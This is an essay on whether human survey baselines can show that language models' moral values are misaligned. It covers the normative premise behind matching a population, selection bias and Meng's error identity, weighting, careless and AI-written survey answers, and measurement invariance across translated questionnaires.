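Suppose that researchers have chosen a population and measured its values perfectly. To conclude that a model ought to change, they still need an argument of roughly this form:

1. Most people in population P hold value V.
2. A model should express the values that most people in P hold.
3. Therefore, the model should express V.

A human baseline can support the first premise, but the second is a moral claim that no survey of people's values can establish. The second premise is probably false as it stands, and studies that treat every gap as misalignment usually leave it unstated.

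The rule that a model should match a population's moral judgments gives contradictory instructions when populations disagree. The American respondents judged the wedding between first cousins much more harshly than the Colombians did, so a model matched to the American sample should treat the wedding as a fairly serious wrong, while one matched to the Colombian sample should not. Someone has to decide which population matters for a given model and give a moral or political reason for the choice.

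The majority may also be wrong. Even if most managers agreed that women are too emotional to lead, an assistant would have no duty to help keep women out of leadership. Santurkar and colleagues made a similar point about matching the opinions of racist groups.

A third problem is that people can hold a value without wanting a machine to express it. Someone might think cousin marriage is wrong and still want an assistant to give no opinion on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the answers PRISM's participants wrote when asked to instruct a model how to behave. Of the 1,500 respondents, 18% objected to a model that was biased or tried to influence its users. PRISM's participants also rated how far they agreed that value alignment is important in a language model. The average was 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a wide spread, compared with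 86 to 89 for qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency.

One repair is to ask people about the model directly. In *ValueCompass* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues described an assistant helping someone with, for example, a healthcare decision, and asked whether such an assistant should align with each of 56 values. The first premise then becomes "most people in P think a model should uphold V". The argument still needs a premise that models should do what most people in P think they should do, but this premise is easier to accept because it resembles the principle behind voting. The Moral Foundations Vignettes only ask respondents how wrong an act is, so a model's distance from the respondents doesn't measure what they want from a model.

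The human sample in *ValueCompass*, however, is small. Its 112 participants were spread over four scenarios in seven countries, an average of four people for each combination. That is too few to establish, for example, what Germans want from an AI system in healthcare.

Another way to repair the argument is to weaken the second premise. If most people in P hold V, that might be one reason for a model to respect V, though stronger reasons could outweigh it. The developer would then need to explain a gap between the model and humans, but the gap would not prove that the model is at fault. This version seems much easier to defend, and it is about as much as a value survey can support.

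It also matters what "express" means. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* distinguishes three ways a model can accommodate diverse values: it can present a range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a particular perspective, or give answers in the same proportions as a target population. Only the last requires a model's ordinary answers to match the human distribution. A model that laid out several views on cousin marriage might score badly on a test of matching even though it did what its developer intended.

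### Match, judge or preserve

Researchers disagree about what the missing premise should be. Sana and colleagues make a strong case for matching a population. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of replies, so somebody's values enter the model even if nobody chose them deliberately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the language of voting theory to describe combining conflicting judgements as a collective decision about what the model should prefer. If this decision is unavoidable, a panel that resembles the public has a better claim to make it than whichever workers happened to sign up.

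Sana and colleagues tested the idea on PRISM. They used a lottery with quotas, like those used to select citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 of the 1,394 available raters so that the panel resembled the US population on seven traits. They trained one model on the panel's ratings and another on the full pool's. Their standard for comparing the models was a set of 75 rules for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 test questions from these rules and judged the answers. The panel's model beat the full pool's in 61.8% of comparisons.

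The result is encouraging, but only 56 of the 145 raters belonged to PRISM's American study. The rest were from Britain and elsewhere. The panel's model still beat one trained on 230 raters from PRISM's American sample in 57.6% of comparisons. Age, religion and education may matter more than nationality here, or the panel may have done well by chance, since the main experiments trained on only one panel drawn by lottery. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values and that democratic legitimacy requires more than demographic resemblance. Their standard is also more than a survey of values, because the Americans who wrote it were voting on rules for an AI system.

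One argument for using considered or expert judgement is that people's immediate preferences can be flawed. Kirk and colleagues raise this argument, although they do not give experts the final word. They ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, because people may want things that harm them, such as a chatbot that behaves like a person, or things that harm others. Some participants may also be better placed than others to judge what counts as harm. People who deliberate together may reach different conclusions from people who answer a survey alone. On this view, a baseline of quick individual ratings measures the wrong thing, however well the researchers chose the sample.

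A standard can come from human rights documents instead of public opinion. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, compared five models with the values of WEIRD countries and also checked the models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. A model that perfectly matched a public's views could still fail the second test if that public rejected equal rights.

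Someone has to choose the experts or the charter, however. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object to Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a short list of written principles, because the public generally has no part in writing the list. Ali and colleagues think expert knowledge should serve democratic inclusion, not replace it. Choosing experts moves the problem of defining the target population to a smaller group, though this doesn't show that the experts are wrong about any particular question.

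Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue for preserving disagreement. In the PRISM answers, 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But they meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted cited sources, some expert consensus, and some unpopular facts that they thought others were suppressing. Among the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Averaging these answers would lead to a mildly human-like chatbot, which might please neither side.

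The percentages count only the values people mentioned in answers of about 40 words, so a person who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. Two human coders also agreed only moderately on which values an answer contained (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

In an experiment by Ali and colleagues, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's verdict. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But training on the average rating, which also merges the raters into one number, reduced toxicity by 0.229, and they found this comparable to using every rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than against averaging. They also treat less toxicity as better and use another model to score it, so the experiment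 doesn't test whether people with minority views were better served.

A more general objection is that a model has to produce an answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale concede that a single model can be only so pluralistic, and some disagreements, such as whether to help the sexist manager, deserve to be settled. This objection is weaker against a human baseline, which doesn't give advice, so researchers can publish the whole distribution and each group's results without deciding who is right.

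For OpenAI's CoVal dataset, about 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for good answers to contested questions, and could add their own. The dataset has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. CoVal-core removes most of the disagreement by keeping at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each question. Hitzig and colleagues admit that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among the participants. They also warn that different prompts, populations and aggregation methods lead to different criteria and scores, and that a higher score is not always better.

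Combining people's ratings into a score involves a lot of discretion. In CoVal-full, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. With a square root, it would count four times as much. CoVal-core weights each of its few criteria equally. In a follow-up on 140 questions, the two versions ordered pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, so the choice between them mattered little there. But both versions came from the same participants, so their agreement is not evidence of how another population would have scored the answers.

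Researchers who are unsure which population to represent can release individual answers along with each respondent's country, age, politics and relation to the product. Others can then reweight the data for a population they consider more appropriate, provided the sample includes members of that population. In the invented example, reweighting the managers' answers could not show what their staff think.

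## Why a larger online panel can still be wrong

Researchers who have chosen a target population may try to make their baseline more accurate by surveying more people. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not necessarily selection bias.

### An error that does not shrink

Suppose that 40% of adults think employers should never read staff messages, and that these adults are 1.5 times as likely as everyone else to join an online panel. Out of every 100 adults, the 40 who hold the view supply as many panel members as 60 of the others would (40 × 1.5 = 60). The remaining 60 adults supply the same number, so half the panel holds the view. More generally, if a share *p* of the population holds a view and its holders are *k* times as likely to join,

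panel share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

This formula does not include the size of the panel, so on average the panel will show 50% whether it has 400 members or 40,000. Only the standard error changes. For a result of 50%, it is √(0.25/n), where *n* is the number of respondents.

| Respondents | Average result | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval includes the true 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
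| 100 | 50% | 5 points | 40% to 60% | about half the time |
| 400 | 50% | 2.5 points | 45% to 55% | about 2% of the time |
| 40,000 | 50% | 0.25 points | 49.5% to 50.5% | practically never |

Increasing the sample from 100 respondents to 40,000 would shrink the margin of error to half a point, but the figure would still be wrong. With only 100, the researchers would at least know that their figure was rough.

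Weaker selection causes a smaller error, but in a large sample even a small error can far exceed the standard error. If people with the view were only 1.1 times as likely to join as people without it, the panel's estimate would be 42.3% instead of the true 40%. This 2.3-point error is smaller than the standard error with 400 respondents but about nine times the standard error with 40,000.

### Meng's error identity

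The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula for the error of any sample average, however the sample came about. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error as a product of three terms:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here *n* is the sample size and *N* is the population size. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. It measures how hard the problem is, because if everyone gave the same answer, one respondent would be enough. The middle term measures the quantity of data, and it falls to zero once the whole population has answered.

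The first term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures the quality of the data. It is the correlation, across everyone in the population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample (1 if yes, 0 if no). If harsh judges are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high. Under random sampling, ρ is zero on average and typically no larger than about 1/√N. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however people entered the sample, but it assumes they answered truthfully.

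The next table applies the identity to the invented panel, in a population of one million adults.

| | 400 members | 40,000 members | 800,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, out of 400,000 with the view | 200 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Joined, out of 600,000 without it | 200 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| ρ | 0.0041 | 0.042 | 0.41 |
| √((N − n)/n) | 50 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| σ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Error (the product) | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |

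As the panel grows from 400 to 40,000 members, the quantity term falls to a tenth and ρ rises tenfold, so the error stays the same. In the small panel, hardly anyone of either opinion is a member, so opinion has almost no correlation with membership. The difference in joining rates is much bigger in the larger panel, which 5% of those with the view and 3.3% of the others have joined. In the last column, everyone with the view has joined, and the panel is still off by 10 points even though it includes 80% of the population.

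Recruiting more people from the same pool therefore leaves the bias unchanged, as long as the two groups keep joining at the same relative rates. A larger panel would help if the new recruits were people the old methods had missed. It would also help if ρ stayed constant as the panel grew, though less than one might expect. Meng calculates that with a ρ of 0.05, answers from half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of 400. The invented panel, whatever its size, is only as accurate as a random sample of 24 people, which also has a typical error of 10 points.

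In real surveys, ρ can be small and still make estimates much less accurate. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. At that value, an estimate based on responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

Meng could estimate ρ only because the election revealed how people had voted. A sample contains no direct information about its own ρ, since everyone in it took part. Researchers who collect moral ratings have no equivalent of an election result, but they can calculate how strong the selection would have to be to matter. With 500 respondents from the roughly 255 million adults in the United States, and ratings with a standard deviation of one point, a ρ of 0.0003 would shift the average by about 0.2 points. That is as much as the difference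 between the Peruvian and American averages for violations of authority. A modest difference in participation could produce this shift. If half the public rated an act one point above the average and half one point below it, the harsher half would need to be only 1.5 times as likely to take part.

### A quarter of a million responses a week

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, statisticians had a rare chance to check very large surveys, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys of American adults.

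| Survey | Responses | Where respondents came from | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | a panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys both overstated vaccination, and in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The small Axios-Ipsos survey's 95% interval included the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves. The CDC's counts also contain errors, but Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10%, which is less than either large survey's overstatement.

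Both large surveys drew their samples at random, one from Facebook users and the other from households, so neither was an ordinary opt-in panel. Selection bias still arose because people needed an account or a listed email address to be included, and not everyone invited replied. A small sample does not guarantee careful recruitment either, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys in the study also missed the CDC figure.

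A biased survey can also get comparisons wrong. The errors of both large surveys grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 14 and 17 points in May, so researchers who relied on them would have overestimated how fast vaccination was spreading. The surveys' state rankings also matched the CDC's poorly in March (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26) but improved by May (0.78 and 0.74).

The surveys also asked whether people were willing to be vaccinated, which is closer to an attitude than the fact of being vaccinated. In late March, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 percentage points below those of the Household Pulse, and the largest difference was 16 points, even though the questions had nearly the same wording. No official count of willingness exists, so we can't tell which survey was closer, but at least one of them must have been far from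 the true figures.

### Online panels against official figures

In June and July 2021, Pew Research Center (2023) tested opt-in recruitment more directly by giving the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. With 5,000 respondents, the standard error of a result near 50% is about 0.7 percentage points before allowing for weighting, so larger errors mostly have other causes.

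Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023) compared survey estimates with official figures on 28 questions. After weighting, the three probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 points (2.3 to 3.0 for individual panels) and the opt-in samples by 5.8 (5.0 to 6.4 for individual samples). On average, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the past week by 12. Careless answers, as well as selection, may have contributed to these errors.

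All three opt-in samples nevertheless came close to the candidates' actual shares of the 2020 presidential vote. This fits Meng's identity, in which ρ is specific to each question. People who join panels may vote much like other people but differ in how often they work or how they judge a disloyal friend. A panel company's record in elections is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on moral questions. Even a good national average can hide errors within groups. Dutwin (2025) writes that opt-in samples often match national benchmarks but are less stable for subgroups, and mentions concern about Hispanic respondents and adults under 30. Dutwin is an executive at AmeriSpeak, which sells access to a probability panel.

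None of Pew's 28 questions asks for a moral judgment, and researchers can check attitudes only against other surveys. In a conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the pollster Gary Langer cites nine studies from 2011 to 2025 in which opt-in samples were less accurate than probability samples on political and social attitudes and behaviour. However, Langer was arguing against opt-in panels, and findings about attitudes such as trust in government may not apply to ratings of moral violations.

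The Moral Foundations Vignettes allow a rough estimate of how much political selection could shift a panel's ratings. Suppose that conservative views correlate at 0.21 with harsher loyalty ratings across the public, as they did among the São Paulo students, and that panel members are half a standard deviation more liberal than the public. Their loyalty ratings would be about 0.1 standard deviations milder (0.21 × 0.5), or less than 0.1 points on the scale from 0 to 4. This is much smaller than the 0.39-point difference between Peru and Argentina. Political selection alone would probably not explain a large gap between a model and a panel, but panel members may also differ from the public in religion, age, or trust in strangers, and these effects could add up.

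### What weighting can repair

Weighting can remove selection bias completely in some cases and barely reduce it in others. Suppose half the adults in the invented population are under 45, and 60% of these younger adults hold the view about staff messages, compared with 20% of older adults. The overall share is still 40%. Two different patterns of joining would produce a panel in which 50% hold the view.

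| | Younger people join three times as often, whatever their view | People with the view join 1.5 times as often, whatever their age |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel under 45 | 75% | 54% |
| Younger members with the view (true figure 60%) | 60% | 69% |
| Older members with the view (true figure 20%) | 20% | 27% |
| Panel result before weighting | 50% | 50% |
| Panel result after weighting by age | 40% | 48% |

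Weighting by age solves the problem in the first case because the younger panel members hold the same views as other younger people. It doesn't solve the problem in the second case, because panel members of each age differ from other people of that age, and the weights only correct the mix of ages. A researcher who has only the panel's answers and the census data doesn't know the 60% and 20% figures, so can't tell whether the weighted result is right.

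Multilevel regression with poststratification is a more elaborate form of the same repair. It has three steps:

1. Researchers fit a statistical model that predicts answers from traits such as age, sex, education and region. When a group has few respondents, the model draws its estimate towards those of similar groups.
2. They use the model to predict the average answer in every combination of traits, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree in Ohio.
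3. They average these predictions, counting each combination according to its size in the census.

The method can correct for many traits at once. With ordinary weights, the only young man without a degree in a sample might have to count as thirty people, which would give his opinions too much influence on the result. The method reduces this problem by drawing the estimates for small groups towards those for similar groups.

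Like simple weighting, the method assumes that people who didn't take part would answer like participants with the same traits. Researchers cannot test this by collecting more answers from panel members. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making opt-in samples more representative also assume that the recorded answers are accurate.

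The vaccine surveys suggest that the assumption can fail badly. The Household Pulse used weights for education, race, age and sex, and still overstated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also weighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey only by age and gender, the main traits in Facebook's weights. This made its estimate one point worse, but still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Careful recruitment apparently mattered more for accuracy than the choice of weights. Langer lists eight studies, including this one, in which adjustments to opt-in surveys did not consistently improve accuracy.

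Weighting can also increase error. In Meng's version of the identity for weighted averages, good weights bring ρ closer to zero, but uneven weights enlarge the middle term, as a smaller sample would. The total error falls only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

For moral questions, the most useful traits to weight by are those that predict moral judgments, such as politics and religion, but these are harder to weight by than age or sex. No census records how many Americans are liberal, and Bradley and colleagues note that there is no unequivocal benchmark for party allegiance. Weighting also cannot correct for groups missing from the sample. The first American survey of the vignettes has no respondents over 40, and a statistical model could only extrapolate older people's ratings from those of younger people.

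### A baseline that has stabilised

Some researchers add participants until the results stop changing. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested persona agents, which are language models set up to play a particular person and stand in for human participants. An automated questioner asked each agent about its life, followed up on its answers, and repeated the opening questions at the end. The researchers then scored whether the answers contradicted one another, matched facts found on the web, and stayed the same when the questions were repeated.

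For the human baseline, 63 people answered the same kinds of questions. Kim and colleagues recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. They recruited across several countries in about five rounds, "until metric values stabilized". They avoided crowdsourcing platforms because they were reasonably worried about AI-generated and low-effort answers.

The resulting averages are precise. People scored 0.90 out of 1 for internal consistency, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the standard error is only about 0.006. But a stable average means only that recruiting more people in the same way would be unlikely to change it. The invented panel's average would also stabilise, at 50%, as more members joined. Snowball sampling might even make results stabilise sooner, since friends tend to resemble each other.

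How much this matters depends on the comparison. Two groups of agents scored 0.16 and 0.31 for internal consistency, and an ordinary group of people would be very unlikely to score that low. The gap was smaller for agreement with outside facts, where the people averaged 0.66 and one group of agents averaged 0.71. Answers score higher on this measure when they include checkable details, such as employers and universities, so the results may depend on participants' jobs. A different group of 63 people could plausibly have scored above the agents. The baseline also measures consistency rather than values, which are likely to differ more between groups of people.

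### Experiments on convenience samples

The main objection to this criticism is that unrepresentative samples often give the right answer. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix et al., 2015) and *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2019) compared experiments on convenience samples with the same experiments on national samples, and most of the results were similar. A panel that is good enough for experimental psychology and political science might seem good enough for a human baseline.

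But an experiment of this kind estimates a difference between conditions. Researchers randomly assign participants to two versions of a question and compare the average answers. If panel members are more lenient than the public by the same amount in both conditions, the leniency cancels. A baseline usually has to give the level of the answers, where nothing cancels. Here is an invented example, with wrongness rated from 1 to 5:

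| | Reading a friend's diary | Reading it after the friend has said not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Online panel | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Language model | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.1 |

The panel gives the correct difference between the two questions, so it would correctly show that the friend's wishes affect the model's answers too little. But it gives the wrong result for the level of each answer. On the first question, the model seems 0.4 points too harsh, although it matches the public exactly. On the second, it seems to match the public, although it is 0.4 points too lenient.

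If the strictest tenth of the public never joins panels, an experiment on panel members could still estimate the average effect of the friend's request quite well. But a comparison of answer distributions based on the Wasserstein distance would treat the missing strict answers as answers that people don't give.

Differences between conditions can also mislead, because they carry over to the public only if panel members react to the change in roughly the same way as other people. Langer cites six studies in which relationships between variables sometimes differed between opt-in and probability samples, and quotes work from 2026 in which question wording had weaker effects in probability panels. Comparisons without random assignment are even less reliable, as the growing errors of the vaccine surveys showed.

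Researchers who can afford only an online panel could still use this by comparing effects as well as levels. Part of Kirgis's result is already a contrast, in which the models were harsher than the Americans on care and milder on loyalty. General leniency in the American sample would not explain why these differences run in opposite directions. A political slant in the sample could explain some of the contrast, because liberals and conservatives also differ on it.

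### What random recruitment costs

Probability panels reduce selection bias without removing it, because the people who agree to join and stay may be unusual. In Pew Research Center's comparison, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Pew links this to an earlier finding that civically engaged adults were overrepresented on its own panel. Such people might also judge some moral violations, such as neglecting a public duty, more harshly.

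Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, combined 1,897 comparisons of probability panels with benchmarks, drawn from 44 studies in 12 countries. They measured relative bias, the size of the error as a share of the benchmark. If the benchmark is 10% and the panel gives 12%, the relative bias is 20%. The pooled average was 23%, but a few extreme cases raised it, and the median was 12%. The analysis did not include opt-in panels, so it doesn't show how they would compare.

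The questions most similar to moral ones had the largest errors. For highly sensitive topics, such as racism, religion and sexuality, the average relative bias was about 42%, compared with 22% for questions that were not sensitive. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of comparisons reduced these figures to 32% and 19%. Some of the error may come from the benchmarks rather than the panels, because some benchmarks are themselves surveys conducted by traditional methods, and people may be less frank with an interviewer than on a website. Questions with ordered answers, the format of most moral ratings, had less relative bias than questions with unordered categories (15% versus 30%). Few of the comparisons concern beliefs, and 44% are about living conditions and background.

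Nonresponse partly explains such errors. Ivanovska and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 23 probability panels, which on average recruited fewer than 20% of the people they approached. They also note that some online surveys of random samples have response rates below 10% and begin to resemble opt-in surveys. Recruiting by post or in person makes probability panels more expensive, but they still cost less than recruiting a new random sample for every survey.

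A cheap opt-in panel can still be the better choice if its bias is small. Suppose a randomly recruited respondent costs ten times as much as an opt-in one, so the same budget buys 400 or 4,000 people. For a view that 40% of the public hold, the standard errors are about 2.4 and 0.8 points. If random recruitment had no bias, the opt-in panel would be more accurate only if its bias were below about 2.3 points. Bias reaches roughly that level when people who hold the view are 1.1 times as likely to join as people who don't. If the biases were as large as Pew's average errors, 2.6 points for random recruitment and 5.8 for opt-in, the typical total error would be about 3.6 points for the 400 people and 5.9 for the 4,000.

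## Whether the answers are real and comparable

Random recruitment determines who receives a questionnaire, but not how they complete it. Some people click through without reading, and some now have a chatbot answer for them. Even attentive people may be answering slightly different questions, for example if some read a translation. Researchers also often give the model different instructions from the ones they give people.

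### Careless and bogus respondents

Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in online polls were bogus, compared with about 1% in panels recruited by post. Bogus respondents tended to choose positive answers, which slightly raised approval ratings. In a later Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share is close to zero.

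Many of these respondents are people who answer only for money. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found a global trade in survey-taking, including Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk (MTurk) accounts. Apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little or no English.

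Random clicking pulls averages towards the middle of the scale. Suppose that 10% of respondents click at random on a scale from 0 to 4, so their average is 2. If attentive people rate a cruel act 3.5, the survey average will be 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.35. If they rate a trivial act 0.5, it will be 0.65. A model that agreed exactly with the attentive people would look slightly too harsh on the cruel act and slightly too lenient on the trivial one.

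Random clicking could explain only a little of Kirgis's result. If 10% of the Americans who rated the Moral Foundations Vignettes had clicked at random, attentive Americans would have averaged about 2.87 on care instead of the recorded 2.78. Their loyalty average would hardly change, because the recorded 1.99 is already at about the midpoint of the scale, where random answers would average. Clifford and colleagues also turned away people who failed an attention check.

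Such checks can remove many people. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) asked Prolific participants about moral dilemmas in three weekly sessions. Each session included a text that looked like another dilemma but ended with an instruction to choose a particular answer. Although Rehren admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks, 15% failed the check in the first session, 19% in the second and 8% in the third. Excluding people who fail makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it adds selection bias if people who skim also have different moral views.

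### Answers written by language models

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of a small group of MTurk workers had used a language model for a summarising task. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could complete whole surveys. According to *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026), this fairly basic agent passed nearly all the filters that online surveys commonly use. Westwood's result did not show how often this happened in practice.

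Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. They gave a set of AI detection tests to 211 people in person and kept five that almost none of them failed but commercial AI agents often failed. They then ran the survey on seven platforms and flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five.

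| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These failure rates only approximate the shares of AI agents. Some of the flagged respondents were probably human, since people at home may look up or paste an answer, which the research assistants would have prevented in the in-person test. The samples are also small; the Qualtrics figure, for example, has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the results as significant penetration by AI bots on all the platforms, but Prolific's failure rate did not differ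 significantly from that of the people tested in person.

A preprint funded by Prolific found much lower rates. Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey firms and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots given the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. The preprint's lead author therefore suspects that old-fashioned scripted bots wrote the flagged answers. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot check its tool. The preprint used participants with high approval ratings, which may explain some of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' figures.

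Both studies found the highest rate on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Researchers who reuse older MTurk data still have to consider when the answers were collected.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood's demonstration is evidence only about agents that receive a link, and that an agent in a well-run panel would also have to maintain a believable account history. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is still useful. Some early evidence of agents on Prolific has also weakened. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable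 to agentic AI* (2026) reported response patterns that its researchers concede were insufficient to establish that bots were present.

Help from chatbots is probably more common than full automation, at least for written answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may not have been using a chatbot. Chatbot use may be much lower for moral ratings, since choosing a number from 0 to 4 takes less effort than asking a chatbot to choose it.

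### A baseline that contains the model

AI-written answers cause a special problem for a human baseline, because researchers would then partly be comparing the model with itself. Let people average *h* on a question and the model *m*, and suppose that a share *c* of the "human" answers come from models that answer as the tested model does. The recorded baseline is (1 − c)h + cm, so

measured gap = m − [(1 − c)h + cm] = (1 − c)(m − h)

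The measured gap between humans and models shrinks by the share of answers that are AI-written. If the true gap is 0.80 points and 20% of the answers are AI-written, researchers will measure 0.64. The Wasserstein distance shrinks by the same proportion, so the diary question's distance of 0.75 would become 0.60. Adding respondents from the same source would not correct this error, which makes models look more human than they are.

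The formula assumes that the respondents' chatbots agree with the tested model. If they differ, the gap will usually shrink less, and it can grow if the chatbots' answers lie on the opposite side of the human average from the tested model's. Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that AI outputs vary far less than people's answers, so a contaminated baseline will probably also understate how much people disagree. The 2026 review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns of "model-shaped distortions" in data that appear human, whether the answers come from autonomous agents or from people who consult a model before answering.

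Zhang and colleagues show how flagged responses can change an average. At the end of their survey, they asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This question probably exaggerates the problem, because people who use AI to take surveys have a reason to approve of it. Their views on other subjects, such as cousin marriage or disloyal mayors, might be typical.

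The American vignette ratings date from 2015, so respondents cannot have used chatbots to produce them. But the averages are published, and a newer model's training data may include them.

New baselines need some protection from AI-written answers. Probability panels have an advantage because an AI agent cannot simply sign up, and *Public opinion trends in American society* describes AI respondents as a substantially greater threat to panels with open sign-up. Stricter identity checks would also help, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry might refuse them. The checks could therefore make a panel less representative even if they kept out more AI respondents.

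### Equal ratings, unequal meanings

Suppose that every respondent is a person who read each question carefully. Their ratings may still not be comparable between countries. Psychologists often describe the relationship between a person's attitude and their rating as

x = a + b × t + e

where *x* is the rating, *t* is the strength of the underlying trait, such as concern for loyalty, and *e* is error. The intercept, *a*, is the rating expected from someone whose trait score is zero. The loading, *b*, is the amount by which the rating rises with each step of the trait. Each question has its own intercept and loading, and translating it can change both.

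Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. Researchers usually test three levels of it:

- Configural invariance requires the same questions to go with the same traits in every group.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how strongly politics predicts concern for loyalty in each country.
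- Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and only then can researchers compare the groups' averages.

An invented example shows why the intercepts matter. Respondents in three countries rate, from 0 to 4, a man who mocks his own football club in front of rival fans. The translators in countries B and C happened to choose a harsher word for "mocks".

| | Intercept (a) | Loading (b) | Average concern for loyalty (t) | Average rating (x) |
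|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Country B | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Country C | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

People in A and B care equally about loyalty, but the average rating is 2.0 in A and 2.4 in B. People in C care less about loyalty than people in A and still appear slightly stricter. A model that averaged 2.0 would match A perfectly and look too lenient for B. Researchers see only the ratings, so they could easily mistake the effect of the translators' word choice for a difference in values.

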